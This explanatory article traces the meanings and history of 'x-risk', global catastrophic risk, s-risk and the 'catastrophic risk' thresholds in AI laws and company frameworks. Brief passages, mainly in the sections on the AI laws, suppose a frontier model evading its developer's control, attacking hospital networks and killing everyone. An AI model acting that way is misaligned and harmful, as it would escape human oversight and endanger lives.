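# "X-risk" and related terms: global catastrophic risk, s-risk and catastrophic risk

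## Where does "x-risk" come from, and what does it stand for?

"X-risk" is short for "existential risk", the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of what it could have become. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the full term into use with a paper he circulated in 2001 and published in 2002. Three related terms often appear beside it. A "global catastrophic risk" is a risk of serious harm on a global scale, whether or not humanity could recover. An "s-risk" is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. "Catastrophic risk" is a looser term, and recent AI laws apply it to events with as few as about 50 deaths or serious injuries.

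The "x" is ambiguous. "Existential" and "extinction" start with the same sound, so a newcomer can expand the abbreviation either way, and dictionaries disagree too. Wiktionary's entry for *x-risk* reads "Initialism of existential risk", while Word Spy, a dictionary of new words, defines *x-risk* as "A danger that could lead to human extinction". A world dictatorship that never ended would fit Wiktionary's definition but not Word Spy's. The forum LessWrong, where the abbreviation is common, defines "existential risk (or x-risk)" to include both extinction and "permanent global totalitarianism". Some people use the short form for extinction alone, but Bostrom's definition of the full term was wider from the start.

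A risk also differs from a catastrophe. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Greaves (2023) writes, "An existential risk is a risk of an existential catastrophe". The risk is the chance that the catastrophe will happen, so there can be a risk even if the catastrophe never happens. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) gives the first atomic explosion as an example. Some people at the time worried that it might ignite the atmosphere in a runaway chain reaction. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom still calls the test the first human-made existential risk, because risk in this sense depends on the best estimate people can make with what they know at the time.

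Specialists also confuse the two. The research group Convergence Analysis cites a paper by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who assumed that a certain kind of pandemic had a one in ten thousand chance of "causing an existential risk". Taken literally, this means that only one such pandemic in ten thousand would put humanity in any danger of extinction, which is implausible because every global pandemic carries at least a little. They presumably meant the chance of causing an existential catastrophe.

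### Three definitions

In 2002, Bostrom defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The word "permanently" excludes disasters from which humanity could recover, however terrible. Bostrom's examples of such disasters are a world war with conventional weapons, a Nazi-style Reich that lasts a decade, and a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan.

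Bostrom's definition refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life", which is broader than *Homo sapiens*. Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, tests that choice with two hypothetical futures. In the first, natural selection turns humans over millions of years into a wiser and kinder species. Under Bostrom's definition, this is not an existential catastrophe, and Torres agrees. In the second, someone uploads a religious extremist's mind to a computer. Copies of that mind multiply, make themselves superintelligent, kill all humans and flourish across the cosmos. This is not an existential catastrophe under the definition either, because intelligent life from Earth survives with its potential intact, but Bostrom has written at length about how to prevent this sort of outcome.

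Whether the second case defeats the definition depends on what "potential" means, and Torres doubts that any fact could settle that. Transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome present human limits, would say that humanity reaches its potential through growth and greater powers. An anarcho-primitivist might say that it does so by returning to hunting and gathering.

Bostrom revised the definition in his 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. (Convergence Analysis dates the new wording to 2012, and a 2011 LessWrong post, *existential-risk.org by Nick Bostrom*, links to a working paper with a similar title.) Under the new definition, an existential risk threatens intelligent life from Earth with either "premature extinction" or the "permanent and drastic destruction" of its potential to develop in a desirable way. The word "premature" is there because humanity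 must end at some point, if only, as Greaves notes, with the heat death of the universe. "Desirable" makes explicit a value judgement that was implicit in the word "potential" in the 2002 version. A civilisation could keep gaining power for a billion years and still have lost everything worth having. The new wording does not settle the case of Torres's extremist machines, but it makes clearer that the question is whether their happy future is desirable.

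In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) reversed the order of definition by defining the catastrophe before the risk. An existential catastrophe is "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", and an existential risk is a risk that threatens such destruction. Extinction is no longer a separate part of the definition, but one way of destroying that potential. Ord also replaces "Earth-originating intelligent life" with "humanity". This is a smaller change than it looks, because he explains, in a passage that appears in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*, that the word should not exclude other animals or the successors of *Homo sapiens*.

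Ord also drops "permanent and drastic" from the definition and explains in the commentary how much loss counts as destruction. The destruction can be nearly complete rather than total, and a remote chance of recovery can remain. Ord deliberately leaves the exact threshold vague. Convergence Analysis would prefer the definition to say "the vast majority of" humanity's potential, because "destruction" alone can suggest total loss. Permanently losing a tenth of humanity's potential would be grave, but neither Bostrom nor Ord would count it as an existential catastrophe.

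The event also doesn't have to look like a disaster. With slow climate change, Ord dates the catastrophe to the point of no return, which could come long before the worst harm. Permanently giving up all further technological progress might qualify too. Ord compares this to parents choosing not to educate their child. Nobody suffers that day, but the damage to the child's future may already be certain.

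An existential catastrophe can therefore be hard to recognise, even for people living through it. Greaves imagines a global totalitarian takeover that seems almost sure to last. If the definition depends on how much value the future actually loses, nobody living under the regime can be certain that a catastrophe has happened, since the regime might fall. Such a definition also includes absurd cases. Helping a stranger across the road would count as an existential catastrophe if, through a long chain of accidents over who is born, it led to a dictatorship a century later. A definition based on *expected* value avoids both problems, because it depends on how the event changes the future's prospects at the time. Greaves leans towards this approach and suggests that Ord's "potential", properly spelled out, amounts to the same thing.

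### The grid

Bostrom's 2002 paper also places existential risks on a grid with ordinary ones. The grid sorts risks by scope (how many people are at risk) and intensity (how badly each of them would fare). Readers have to imagine probability as a third dimension. The grid has six boxes, and the one for existential risks contains only an X.

Bostrom showed a larger version at the 2006 Singularity Summit, hosted by the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a transhumanist think tank that Bostrom founded with the sociologist James Hughes, published the transcript as *Bostrom talk on X-Risk and AI transcribed* (2007). Bostrom begins with a car theft, which is personal in scope because it affects one person, and "endurable" in intensity because that person can get over it and still have a good life. Permanent brain damage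 also affects one person, but it is "terminal" because it ends that person's chance of a good life. A lifetime in prison is terminal for the same reason, even though the person is still alive.

A thinner ozone layer is global and endurable, because it affects everyone but people can cope with it. Ageing is global and terminal, because it will kill everyone now alive unless someone finds a cure. But a later generation could still find one, so ageing does not close off the whole future. To separate ageing from extinction, the larger grid has a "transgenerational" row for losses that fall on all later generations as well. It also has an "imperceptible" column for losses that hardly anybody would notice, such as the permanent loss of one species of beetle.

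| Scope | Imperceptible | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transgenerational | Loss of one beetle species | *Global catastrophic* | *Global catastrophic*: **existential risks** |
| Global | | *Global catastrophic*: thinner ozone layer | *Global catastrophic*: ageing |
| Local | | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Personal | | Stolen car | Fatal car crash |

(The recession, the genocide and the fatal crash come from the 2002 grid.)

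Bostrom called the four boxes at the top right "global catastrophic risk", which was also the subject of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book that Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) brought out two years later. Existential risks fill only the corner box, so on this grid every existential risk is also a global catastrophic risk, but a global catastrophic risk need not be existential. Ageing is an odd entry to list alongside nuclear war, but Bostrom told the audience that the entries were illustrations, not the biggest or most typical examples.

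Torres's more serious complaint is that the rows mix extent in space (personal, local and global) with extent in time (transgenerational). A harm can be both local and transgenerational, as the bombing of Hiroshima was. Torres would therefore split scope into space and time, and call a risk existential when it is global in space, transgenerational in time and terminal in intensity. This picks out the same corner box as before but makes it clearer why ageing falls outside it.

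A risk's position on the grid does not depend on how likely it is. A large enough impact belongs in the corner box, but in the talk Bostrom called the danger from asteroids and comets "real but knowably small". For existential risk as a whole, he cited 25% from his own earlier paper, 30% over 500 years from the philosopher John Leslie, and 50% over a century from the astronomer Martin Rees, then admitted that all these numbers were "really grabbed from a hat, to some extent". His argument did not depend on them, because he said that with so much at stake, even 1% would deserve attention.

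### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

In his 2002 paper, Bostrom sorts existential risks into four classes. Only one, the "bang", requires extinction. In a bang, a fairly sudden disaster, such as an attack with self-replicating nanotechnology or a mistake in programming a superintelligent machine, wipes out intelligent life from Earth. Bostrom calls this the most obvious kind of existential risk.

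In a "crunch", human life goes on but can never develop into "posthumanity", Bostrom's label for the flourishing that civilisation might reach if everything went well. Exhausted resources could cause this, as could a misguided world government that halted technological progress. In a "shriek", some kind of posthumanity arrives, but it is only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable. One example in the talk is a single human mind that someone uploads and repeatedly enhances until it takes over. Bostrom said this would preserve one little element of humanity, "but it should have been all of us rather than just one".

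The "whimper" is slower. A posthuman civilisation arises, then gradually and irrevocably loses almost everything people value. People might change their own natures through a series of small, attractive steps and end up in a state they would never have chosen had they foreseen it.

Three of these classes define success as reaching posthumanity, a standard that readers who do not share the transhumanist hope may find hard to accept. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the field, trace its first wave of research to that outlook. Ord's later list is still broad but does not depend on posthumanity. It consists of extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives in a terrible form.

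Greaves defends that breadth by arguing that analysts worry just as much about outcomes that are about as bad as extinction but leave people alive. For example, a nuclear war might permanently reduce the survivors to subsistence, or extreme climate change might permanently cut the number of people the Earth can support. Greaves has some sympathy with the complaint that "existential" is a strange word for such outcomes, since many of them are not obviously about the existence of anything. One possible reply is that they concern the existence of a flourishing future. Greaves keeps the word mainly because everyone else already uses it.

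### How the short form spread

Bostrom at first wrote the term out in full, as in his announcement of a draft of *Existential Risks* on 12 May 2001 on the Extropians mailing list, a transhumanist forum (Bostrom 2001). The full phrase was still in use in the same circles five years later. In June 2006 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued with a critic in an email thread about two draft papers, and the subject line of his message contains "AI and existential risk" (Yudkowsky 2006).

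The earliest use of "x-risk" found so far dates from the following month. On 5 July 2006 James Hughes sent a newspaper column by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, about why people fear terrorism more than global warming, to a mailing list "For discussion of existential risks". The email's subject line began with "[x-risk]". A copy is still online because Emerson (2006) forwarded the email to another list, SL4, the same day. List software often adds a tag like this to every message, so "x-risk" was probably the list's own label and may be older than the email.

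Word Spy's earliest quotation, from fourteen months later, is the IEET's headline of 8 September 2007 on the transcript of Bostrom's talk. Bostrom says "existential risk" throughout the talk, so the abbreviation came from whoever wrote the headline. Hughes, who sent the 2006 email, co-founded the IEET with Bostrom, so both early uses come from one small transhumanist circle. The term may be older than both. Neither the email nor the headline includes an explanation of the "x", so deriving it from the X in the 2002 grid would be a guess. The long form also remained in use, as in the Lifeboat Foundation's blog post *State of Existential Risk in 2007* (January 2007).

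By these dates, "x-risk" is older than the two communities that did most to spread it. LessWrong opened in 2009. According to Beard and Torres, effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how donations and careers can do the most good, grew after 2009 and brought a second, much larger wave of interest in existential risk. In November 2012, Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute, published a LessWrong post called "How can I reduce existential risk from AI?". Word Spy and Wiktionary quote different sentences from it. In Word Spy's extract, "x-risk" follows a remark about "the risk of human extinction", while in Wiktionary's, AI is "the most pressing x-risk" among "all other existential risks", so a reader of the post could take "x-risk" to mean either extinction risk or existential risk.

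By mid-2013 the abbreviation had become the name of a research field. *X-Risk Roll Call*, a LessWrong post from that year, is a long list of researchers and their degrees for people hoping to get into "x-risk research", and it calls those already in the field "x-riskers". The term then reached the general press. In September 2014 the *Chronicle of Higher Education* quoted Jaan Tallinn, who gave about $500,000 a year to such research and had helped start two institutes for it, on the need to push "this X-risk ecosystem forward". In August 2015 Dylan Matthews of *Vox* reported from an effective altruism conference at Google that almost everyone there wanted to discuss only one X-risk, artificial intelligence. Word Spy has a 2015 quotation about EA Global, the movement's conference, that introduces "existential risks, or X-risks" to general readers and explains the idea entirely in terms of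 human extinction.

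## How many deaths make a risk "global catastrophic" or "catastrophic"?

Bostrom's grid separates global catastrophic risks from smaller ones without giving a death toll. Bostrom and Cirkovic came closer to giving one on the website for the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, where they require the damage to be both serious and global in scale. They exclude an event that kills 10,000 people or does $10 billion of damage, such as a major earthquake, but include one that kills 10 million people or costs $10 trillion, such as an influenza pandemic, even if some region of the world escapes unharmed. They saw no need "at this stage" to set an exact cut-off, so a disaster that killed half a million people might or might not count.

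Some readers have since treated the upper figure as a minimum. In his review of the book in *Risk Analysis*, Seth Baum gives its definition as "roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damages or more". But the book offers 10 million deaths as a clear case, so an event that killed a million people could still be a global catastrophe on its loose definition. Baum and Barrett (2018) come closer to the original by describing the book's threshold as a range from 10,000 to 10 million deaths, although their dollar figures, $1 billion to $1 trillion, are a tenth of the book's.

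Other researchers have set much higher thresholds, expressed as percentages of humanity. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2016) put the minimum at the death of 10% of humanity, and Atkinson (1999) put it at 25%. In a population of about 8 billion, those are 800 million and 2 billion deaths, or 80 and 200 times the book's clear case. Metaculus, a forecasting website, has used a fall of at least 10% in the human population within five years, and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest, also used 10% over five years. Effective altruists usually seem to use the term for something well above 10 million deaths, and some put the rough cut-off at 100 million.

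A fixed number of deaths also becomes a smaller percentage of the population as the population grows. Ten million deaths would have been about one person in 180 in 1918 and would be about one in 800 today. A percentage is therefore better for judging whether civilisation could absorb the loss, while a fixed number gives each death the same weight however many people are alive.

Some definitions don't use a death count. Maher and Baum (2013) and Baum and Handoh (2014) call an event a global catastrophe if it exceeds the resilience of global civilisation and causes its collapse. On that view, whether a given death toll is catastrophic depends on how resilient civilisation is. The funder Open Philanthropy has used a definition that ranges from human extinction to a dramatic slowdown in the growth of living standards, which need not kill anyone.

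Even people who agreed on a number would have to decide what to count. Cancer, a test case raised by the research organisation RAND in its work on global catastrophic risk, kills about 10 million people a year. By number alone, it would be a new global catastrophe every year. Few people would call it one, because the deaths come steadily and societies have built hospitals, insurance and family life around them. A pandemic that killed 10 million people in a few months would do further damage by overwhelming those institutions. Bostrom and Cirkovic similarly write that much of the damage from many disasters comes from "second-order impacts on social order".

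The Metaculus wording implicitly excludes cancer, because steady deaths don't shrink the population if births outnumber them. Bostrom, by contrast, included ageing in the 2006 grid, though it is at least as gradual as cancer. Whether an ongoing harm can count as a global catastrophe is therefore a separate question from how many deaths are required, and most published cut-offs don't address it.

### California's definition, clause by clause

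Legislators have set a far lower threshold for "catastrophic risk" from AI. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025. The full definition is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the act in an online collection of AI laws and policies. It has several parts, and a risk must satisfy all of them.

The risk must be "foreseeable and material", so likelihood has some bearing on whether the term applies, unlike on Bostrom's grid. The risk must also come from a developer's work on a frontier model, which is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A smaller model cannot pose a "catastrophic risk" in this sense, however dangerous it is. But the legislature uses the term more broadly in the act's opening findings, where it warns that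 models "behind the frontier" may one day pose "significant catastrophic risk" and require further laws.

The developer's activity must "materially contribute" to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or that destroys or damages property worth more than $1 billion. Deaths and serious injuries count together, so 51 serious injuries would be enough even if nobody died. The property can be intangible.

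All of this harm must arise from a single incident. If a model contributed to ten deaths in each of a hundred unconnected incidents, none would reach the threshold, even though a thousand people had died. This clause excludes slow and scattered harms, much as Metaculus's five-year limit does.

The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of three things:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
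- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

These conditions rule out many deadly accidents. Suppose a hospital uses a frontier model to calculate drug doses, and an ordinary mistake in the model's output kills 60 patients. The death toll is high enough, but the accident does not meet the conditions because it does not involve a weapon, a crime or an escape from control.

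The term also excludes risks from information that is already publicly available in much the same form from a source other than this kind of general-purpose AI model. It excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and harm that a frontier model causes in combination with other software if the model itself did not materially contribute.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk has no upper limit, so it includes the risk of an AI system escaping its developer's control and killing everyone, which is also an existential risk. The definition doesn't require global scale, so it can also cover the risk of an attack on one town.

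Developers' legal duties depend on the threshold. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and any frontier developer must report harm from such a risk to the state within 15 days of discovering it. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions of "frontier model" and two related terms every year, starting by January 2027. "Catastrophic risk" is not one of those terms, so the figure of 50 will probably stay until legislators change it.

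### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York's original bill for the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act used a higher number. TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* reported that the bill defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

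The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses California's definition almost word for word, and the law firm Morrison Foerster treats the two as the same in *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. This change roughly halved New York's casualty threshold. A separate section excludes losses in equity value, so a fall in a company's share price could not by itself make an incident catastrophic. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

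Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, as WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reported. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same threshold, the same three kinds of model behaviour and the same exclusions. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers do not have to publish a safety framework or hire outside auditors until a year later.

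A federal version, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), is still a bill. Representative Jay Obernolte and colleagues introduced it on 23 July 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September.

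The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the state laws' figures but changes the first kind of behaviour in two ways. It adds cyber weapons to the list of weapons and replaces "expert-level" help with help "that is not publicly available". A model that gave a novice modest but unpublished advice might meet the federal test but not California's. Like New York's law, the bill excludes lost equity value.

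According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Representative Trahan's office, the bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". It would stop states from imposing new duties in the same areas. The summary gives the threshold as "50+ deaths or serious injuries", but the bill sets it at "more than 50 people", so the minimum is 51.

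### Company frameworks and the EU

OpenAI uses two thresholds. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, of May 2026, sets out how the company meets its legal obligations, and the risks it covers include a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage in one incident. The sentence that sets this threshold does not mention serious injuries, which count towards California's threshold of 50. The April 2025 version of the company's *Preparedness Framework* covers "severe harm", meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI deliberately set that threshold high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. The newer document notes that the older one may define catastrophic risk differently.

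Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, also gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of catastrophic risk. Both companies' policies thus started well above the level that California later wrote into law.

The European Union's AI Act uses a broader term, "systemic risk", which has no minimum number of deaths. It covers risks that are specific to the most capable general-purpose models and have a significant impact on the EU market. That impact can come from the models' reach or from harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and the effects must be able to spread at scale. An AI-run campaign to distort an election could qualify without injuring anyone. OpenAI's governance framework therefore covers "harmful manipulation", which is not among California's three kinds of behaviour.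 The framework uses "systemic" for both the Californian and the European categories, so readers can't tell from the word alone which test applies.

### The thresholds side by side

| Source | Deaths | Money | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom and Cirkovic: does not count | 10,000 | $10 billion | Global |
| Bostrom and Cirkovic: counts | 10 million | $10 trillion | Global, though a region may escape |
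| Cotton-Barratt and colleagues | 10% of humanity | None | Global |
| Metaculus | 10% fall in population | None | Global, within five years |
| Atkinson | 25% of humanity | None | Global |
| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 | More than 50, including serious injuries | Over $1 billion in property | One incident, with one of three behaviours by a frontier model |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | More than 50, including serious injuries | Over $1 billion in property | As above, plus help with cyber weapons |
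| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | More than 50 | $1 billion in property | One incident |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Thousands, including grave injuries | Hundreds of billions | Harm from advanced AI |
| EU AI Act ("systemic risk") | None | None | Significant impact on the EU market |

Bostrom and Cirkovic's figure of ten million deaths is 200,000 times California's figure of 50. The real gap is wider, because the California figure includes people who survive with serious injuries, while Bostrom and Cirkovic count only deaths. Their example of a disaster too small to qualify has 10,000 deaths, which is 200 times the California figure. An incident that killed thousands of people could therefore be catastrophic under California law but far too small to be a global catastrophe in the book's sense.

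The gap in money is smaller, at 10,000 to one. Both of Bostrom and Cirkovic's markers work out to $1 million per death, compared with about $20 million per casualty in the state laws. Neither ratio is meant as a price on a life, but because the ratios differ, no single factor converts one scale into the other.

### Two test cases

Suppose a frontier model attacks the computer networks of several hospitals and 60 patients die. The death toll is far too small for any of the numerical definitions of global catastrophic risk, and it is below the threshold of thousands in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. The attack meets the definition in California's SB 53 if the danger was foreseeable and the model acted with no meaningful human oversight. It probably does not if a human hacker directed the model throughout, because SB 53's clause on helping people build weapons leaves out cyber weapons. The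 equivalent clause in the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, includes them, so the 60 deaths could count under that bill if the model's help was not publicly available.

The 1918 influenza pandemic was a global catastrophe by Bostrom and Cirkovic's standard, but not by the 10% or 25% cut-offs. The historians Niall Johnson and Juergen Mueller estimated in 2002 that it killed about 50 million people, and said the true toll might be twice that. The lower figure is five times the 10 million deaths that Bostrom and Cirkovic treat as a clear case. The world then had about 1.8 billion people, so the pandemic killed roughly 3% of them, or 6% on the higher figure. It was not an existential catastrophe, since humanity recovered.

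The pandemic would also fall outside all of the AI laws because no AI model was involved, even though its death toll was about a million times their threshold. If someone released a similar virus today with expert-level help from a frontier model, the 51st death would cross SB 53's threshold, unless the model had supplied only information that was already public.

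## What is an s-risk, and is it a kind of x-risk?

An s-risk, short for "suffering risk", is defined only by how much suffering an event would cause, whereas most of the thresholds above are based on deaths or money. The victims could be people, animals or, if such things are possible, conscious computer programs. An s-risk need not involve any deaths, and a disaster that killed everyone painlessly would not count as one.

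An s-risk must involve an enormous amount of suffering. In a 2017 introductory talk, published online as the Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risks*, Max Daniel illustrated this with a story from the television series *Black Mirror*. A technician wants Greta, a digital copy of a human mind, to run her owner's smart home. When she refuses, he speeds up her experience of time so that she endures months of solitary confinement in a few seconds. Daniel said that this was not an s-risk, but that the same treatment of a vast population of uploaded minds could be.

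### Origins of the term

The idea of an s-risk is older than the term. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011) asked how space settlement by humans or their machines would affect the total amount of suffering. Colonists might spread wild animals to other planets. Scientists with huge computers might run simulations detailed enough to feel pain, and useful pieces of software inside an advanced AI might work enough like a brain's pain circuits to suffer too. Tomasik wrote the essay in December 2011 and revised it until 2019. In the current version, he estimates a probability of about 70% that space colonisation would cause more suffering than it prevented, not counting happiness.

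Tomasik helped found the Foundational Research Institute in 2013, and it took up the subject. David Althaus and Lukas Gloor introduced the term "s-risk" in a September 2016 article, now online as the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016). The article reached LessWrong that October. Althaus and Gloor wanted a separate term because Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers both extinction and futures full of suffering, and because many people used "existential risk" to mean only extinction.

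Accounts differ on who coined the term. Althaus and Gloor write in a footnote that Tomasik "essentially coined" it, while the Effective Altruism Foundation's 2018 announcement, *Launching the EAF Fund*, partly credits Gloor. Tomasik's title contains most of the long form, "risks of astronomical suffering", so both accounts could be right. In March 2020, Jonas V announced on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, that the institute had changed its name to the Center on Long-Term Risk.

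An s-risk can arise without anyone being cruel. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* sorts the possible causes into side effects of pursuing another goal, deliberate harm, and natural processes that nobody intervenes to stop. Daniel thought deliberate cruelty was only a tiny part of the problem. The first conscious AIs might be unable to tell anyone that they were suffering, and an AI with a trivial goal might run sentient simulations because they were useful. Rival powers might also extort concessions by threatening to cause suffering, even if all of them disliked it.

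### Two definitions

Under the original definition, an s-risk is a risk of far more suffering than the Earth has seen in its whole history. This threshold is absolute, so a civilisation could pass it just by being very large. Althaus and Gloor give the example of a future with 10^35 happy individuals and 10^25 unhappy ones. Only one individual in ten billion would be unhappy, but the number of unhappy individuals would be about 140 trillion times the number of land animals that people killed for meat in 2020.

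When the Effective Altruism Foundation announced a fund for reducing s-risks in late November 2018, it described them as "worst-case risks". A reader quoted the 10^35 example and replied that this would be "a pretty amazing outcome", not something to prevent. The fund's managers agreed to change the wording. They were already considering redefining the term to cover only the few percent of scenarios that account for most of the suffering they expected.

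The Center on Long-Term Risk's new definition refers to "suffering in cosmically significant amounts", where "significant" means large relative to expected future suffering. Expected future suffering is the average across possible futures, weighted by their probability, and includes only suffering that people could do something about. The center adopted this wording some time after December 2019, when it still used the old definition but warned that the definition might soon change.

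Gloor gave two reasons for the change in a 2022 comment on Michael Aird's post *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* (MichaelA 2020). First, the old definition could apply to a galaxy-wide utopia where people sometimes had headaches, and calling that an s-risk seemed to imply that the whole utopia ought to be prevented. Second, if the term covered cases that even people focused on suffering would not prioritize, readers might conclude that s-risks in general were unimportant.

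Another reader of the fund announcement objected that the new threshold was unclear. It could mean that an event is an s-risk if it would raise expected suffering well above its present level. A disaster that is 99.9% likely and would cause 1,000 units of suffering would then not count, because expected suffering is already 999 units and the disaster would raise it by only one. The reader suggested comparing the future with the disaster to the future without it, which gives a difference of 1,000 units, so the disaster would count.

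This solves the first problem but creates another, as the reader also pointed out. Suppose a war has a 50% chance of happening and would cause 100 units of suffering, while a far worse outcome has a one in 100,000 chance and would cause a million units. Expected suffering is 50 plus 10, or 60 units, so the war easily counts as an s-risk. If new evidence raises the chance of the worse outcome to 1%, expected suffering rises to 10,050 units. The war would cause about 1% of that, so it may no longer be an s-risk, even though nothing about the war has changed.

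Nobody in the thread replied to this objection. A threshold that moves with the evidence makes sense for a group deciding where to spend its money, but it makes "s-risk" harder to use as a fixed category. The older definition is still in use. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Facing Up to the Worst*, from late 2025, compares s-risks with all past suffering on Earth.

### Are s-risks existential risks?

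Daniel introduced s-risks as the worst kind of existential risk. On a grid of scope and severity like Bostrom's, Daniel placed them beyond human extinction on both axes. They are wider in scope because they could affect sentient life throughout the universe, not just all future generations of humans. They are more severe because they add something bad as well as removing everything valuable.

This is a good argument that an s-risk could be worse than extinction, but it doesn't show that every s-risk is existential. Bostrom's definition requires either extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of potential, and a future could contain vast suffering without either. The Center on Long-Term Risk conceded this in a June 2019 addition to the talk, with the example of a universe that is one-quarter suffering and three-quarters happiness. Anyone who thinks the happiness outweighs the suffering could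 regard that universe as realizing humanity's full potential.

Neither definition of s-risk requires the harm to be permanent. If a civilisation caused astronomical suffering for a million years, then stopped and flourished for billions more, the s-risk would have happened, but the civilisation would have kept most of its potential.

LessWrong's wiki has taken two positions on whether s-risks are existential risks. The older entry, *Suffering risk*, counts "many s-risks" as existential under Bostrom's definition. A later entry, *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)* by ignoranceprior, Bensinger and eFish, drops the "many" and calls s-risks "an example of existential risk". The older wording fits Bostrom's definition better because it allows for exceptions.

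In *S-risk FAQ*, Baumann (2017) describes two possible views of how s-risks relate to existential risks, without choosing between them. On the first, the categories overlap. An uncontrolled AI could be both an s-risk and an existential risk, while an empty universe would be only an existential catastrophe. A thriving civilisation that relied on software that suffers would be only an s-risk. On the second view, humanity's "potential" means its potential for a future without severe suffering, so every s-risk is existential by definition. Bostrom's wording permits either view because it doesn't specify what humanity's potential is.

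MichaelA argues that some s-risks are existential risks and others are not. The post's three Venn diagrams show catastrophes rather than risks, and MichaelA suggests calling an s-risk that comes true a "suffering catastrophe". The first diagram divides existential catastrophes into extinction and "failed continuation", in which humanity survives but loses its potential. The second adds global catastrophes, which include every extinction but not every failed continuation. The third shows suffering, existential and global catastrophes as three overlapping circles.

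The second diagram conflicts with Bostrom's 2006 grid, where every existential risk is also a global catastrophic risk. MichaelA uses Bostrom and Cirkovic's looser definition, whose examples are mass death and economic damage, and some existential catastrophes would involve neither. Ord's examples include a world that permanently adopts a single fundamentalist religion and one where people replace themselves with machines that cannot feel. Most people alive at the time might welcome such a change, and nobody would have to die suddenly.

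### Six cases

The table applies the four terms to six outcomes. It uses Bostrom and Cirkovic's examples for global catastrophes and the older, absolute definition for s-risks.

| Outcome | Extinction | Existential | Global catastrophe | S-risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painless extinction | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Permanent collapse of civilisation | No | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Lasting totalitarian rule | No | Yes | Only with mass death or economic ruin | Only if the suffering is astronomical |
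| Today's factory farming | No | No | No | No |
| Factory farming spread through space | No | Depends on values | No | Yes |
| Flourishing civilisation with vast suffering | No | Depends on values | No | Yes |

The first row holds only if nothing worse follows. If an AI killed everyone painlessly and then ran huge numbers of simulations that suffered, that would be an s-risk as well. A collapse would probably cause terrible suffering, but among far fewer people than a civilisation spread through space could contain.

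Totalitarian rule is harder to classify. For MichaelA, a stable global regime that keeps billions of people in slavery-like conditions for generations is a suffering catastrophe. The Center for Reducing Suffering also lists an entrenched global dictatorship among its examples, but adds that a dystopia qualifies only if the suffering is astronomical, for instance because it spreads to other planets. A dictatorship that lasted a century would not qualify under either description.

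Factory farming today cannot meet the older definition of an s-risk, because the suffering it causes is part of the total that an s-risk must vastly exceed. Still, DiGiovanni cites a figure of about 70 billion land animals killed for meat in 2020, up from at least 10 billion in 1970, and thinks that factory farming has plausibly caused a large share of all the suffering in Earth's history. It isn't a global catastrophe in Bostrom and Cirkovic's sense either, because they define the term by damage to human well-being. Nor is it an existential catastrophe, since people could still abolish it.

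If factory farming spread to billions of planets, it would be an s-risk under the older definition. It would probably be one under the later definition too, unless people already expected far more suffering from other sources. Whether it would also be an existential risk depends on how much the animals' suffering reduces the value of the future. Someone who gives animals no moral weight would see no loss of potential, but someone who gives them a lot might see the whole future as a failure.

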